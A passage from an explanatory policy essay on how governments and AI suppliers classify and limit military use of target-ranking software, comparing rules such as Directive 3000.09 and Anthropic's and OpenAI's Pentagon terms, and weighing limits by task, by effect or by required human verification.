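| Article 36 | Disputed | The state's own lawyers, if someone tells them |
| Directive 3000.09 | Only if the program is part of a weapon | Pentagon reviewers, but nothing obliges anyone to ask them |
| Political Declaration | Yes | The state that uses the program |
| Google's principles of 2018 | Unclear | Google's staff, if they can see how the customer uses it |
| Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon | Yes, and they allow both uses | The Pentagon and its contractors |
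| OpenAI's agreement of 2026 | Yes, and it allows both uses if they are lawful | The Pentagon, and perhaps OpenAI |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's terms a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk scores that the government version of Claude recorded for them.

Without such access, a supplier can only ask its customers what they are doing. An Anthropic executive reportedly put such a question to a contractor after the operation to capture Venezuela's president. Michael's memorandum cited the question as a reason to distrust the company, although Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use. This may discourage other suppliers from asking.

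OpenAI may be able to see more of how its models are used, because it said it would run them in the cloud with its own safety software and keep staff with security clearances involved. Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to employees. He led a competitor and was in a dispute at the time, but his doubt is reasonable, because a prompt to rank forty vehicles may not show whether the answer will guide a patrol or an air strike.

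Outsiders have often been the first to discover a change of use. Microsoft, for example, restricted services to an Israeli defence unit only after journalists reported what the unit stored on them. Armed forces are much better placed to detect such changes because they hold the records of who opened a list and what happened next, but none of the rules in the table requires them to show those records to anyone else.

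### Three ways to classify a ranking program

A better rule would need to specify how the program is classified and how anyone would know if that changed. Suppose the program ranks 200 detections a day, analysts have time to review 50, and officers attack 10. Governments could limit the program's use by task, by effect or by requiring human checks before an attack.

A limit based on task is the easiest to write into a contract. The program counts as support while its list goes to analysts, and as target selection once the list goes to the staff who plan attacks. The contract could name the units that may receive the list and require a new review before anyone adds another. This would take little effort and would catch an official change in who receives the list, but it would miss an analyst who reads the top ten entries to a targeting officer over the telephone.

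A limit by effect applies when the ranking changes whom the army attacks, whatever the program is labeled. To test this, the army could give the same 200 detections to two teams, one with the program's ranking and one with a chronological list, and ask each to propose ten targets. If the teams agree on nine, the program is mostly saving time. If they agree on only four, the ranking may be determining many of the others. Two teams without the software would also disagree sometimes, so the army would need to measure that first. This test is the best way to find out what the program does, but few armies would want to run it during a war, and fewer would publish the result.

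A rule requiring human verification applies to the attack, so it works whether the program counts as support or combat. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the ICRC thinks that relying on a single system's output is unlikely to be enough to lawfully decide that something is a military target. It wants users to be able to check the output against another source and to have enough time to think. For the lorry, an officer might have to use a source that the program did not use to confirm that it carries a radar, and record which source that was.

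The rule has to define a real check, because the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds confirming that a target was male was also verifying the software's output. An army could test its staff by adding known errors to the list, with a safeguard against anyone firing at them. The check is working fairly well if staff catch 18 of 20 errors, but not if they catch only 4. Even a perfect check, though, can't recover the 150 detections that nobody looked at.

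A verification rule would also limit the number of attacks. If each target took half an hour to check, one officer could check ten a day, but checking a thousand a day would require about 63 officers working eight-hour shifts. A commander without that many officers would have to attack fewer targets or break the rule.
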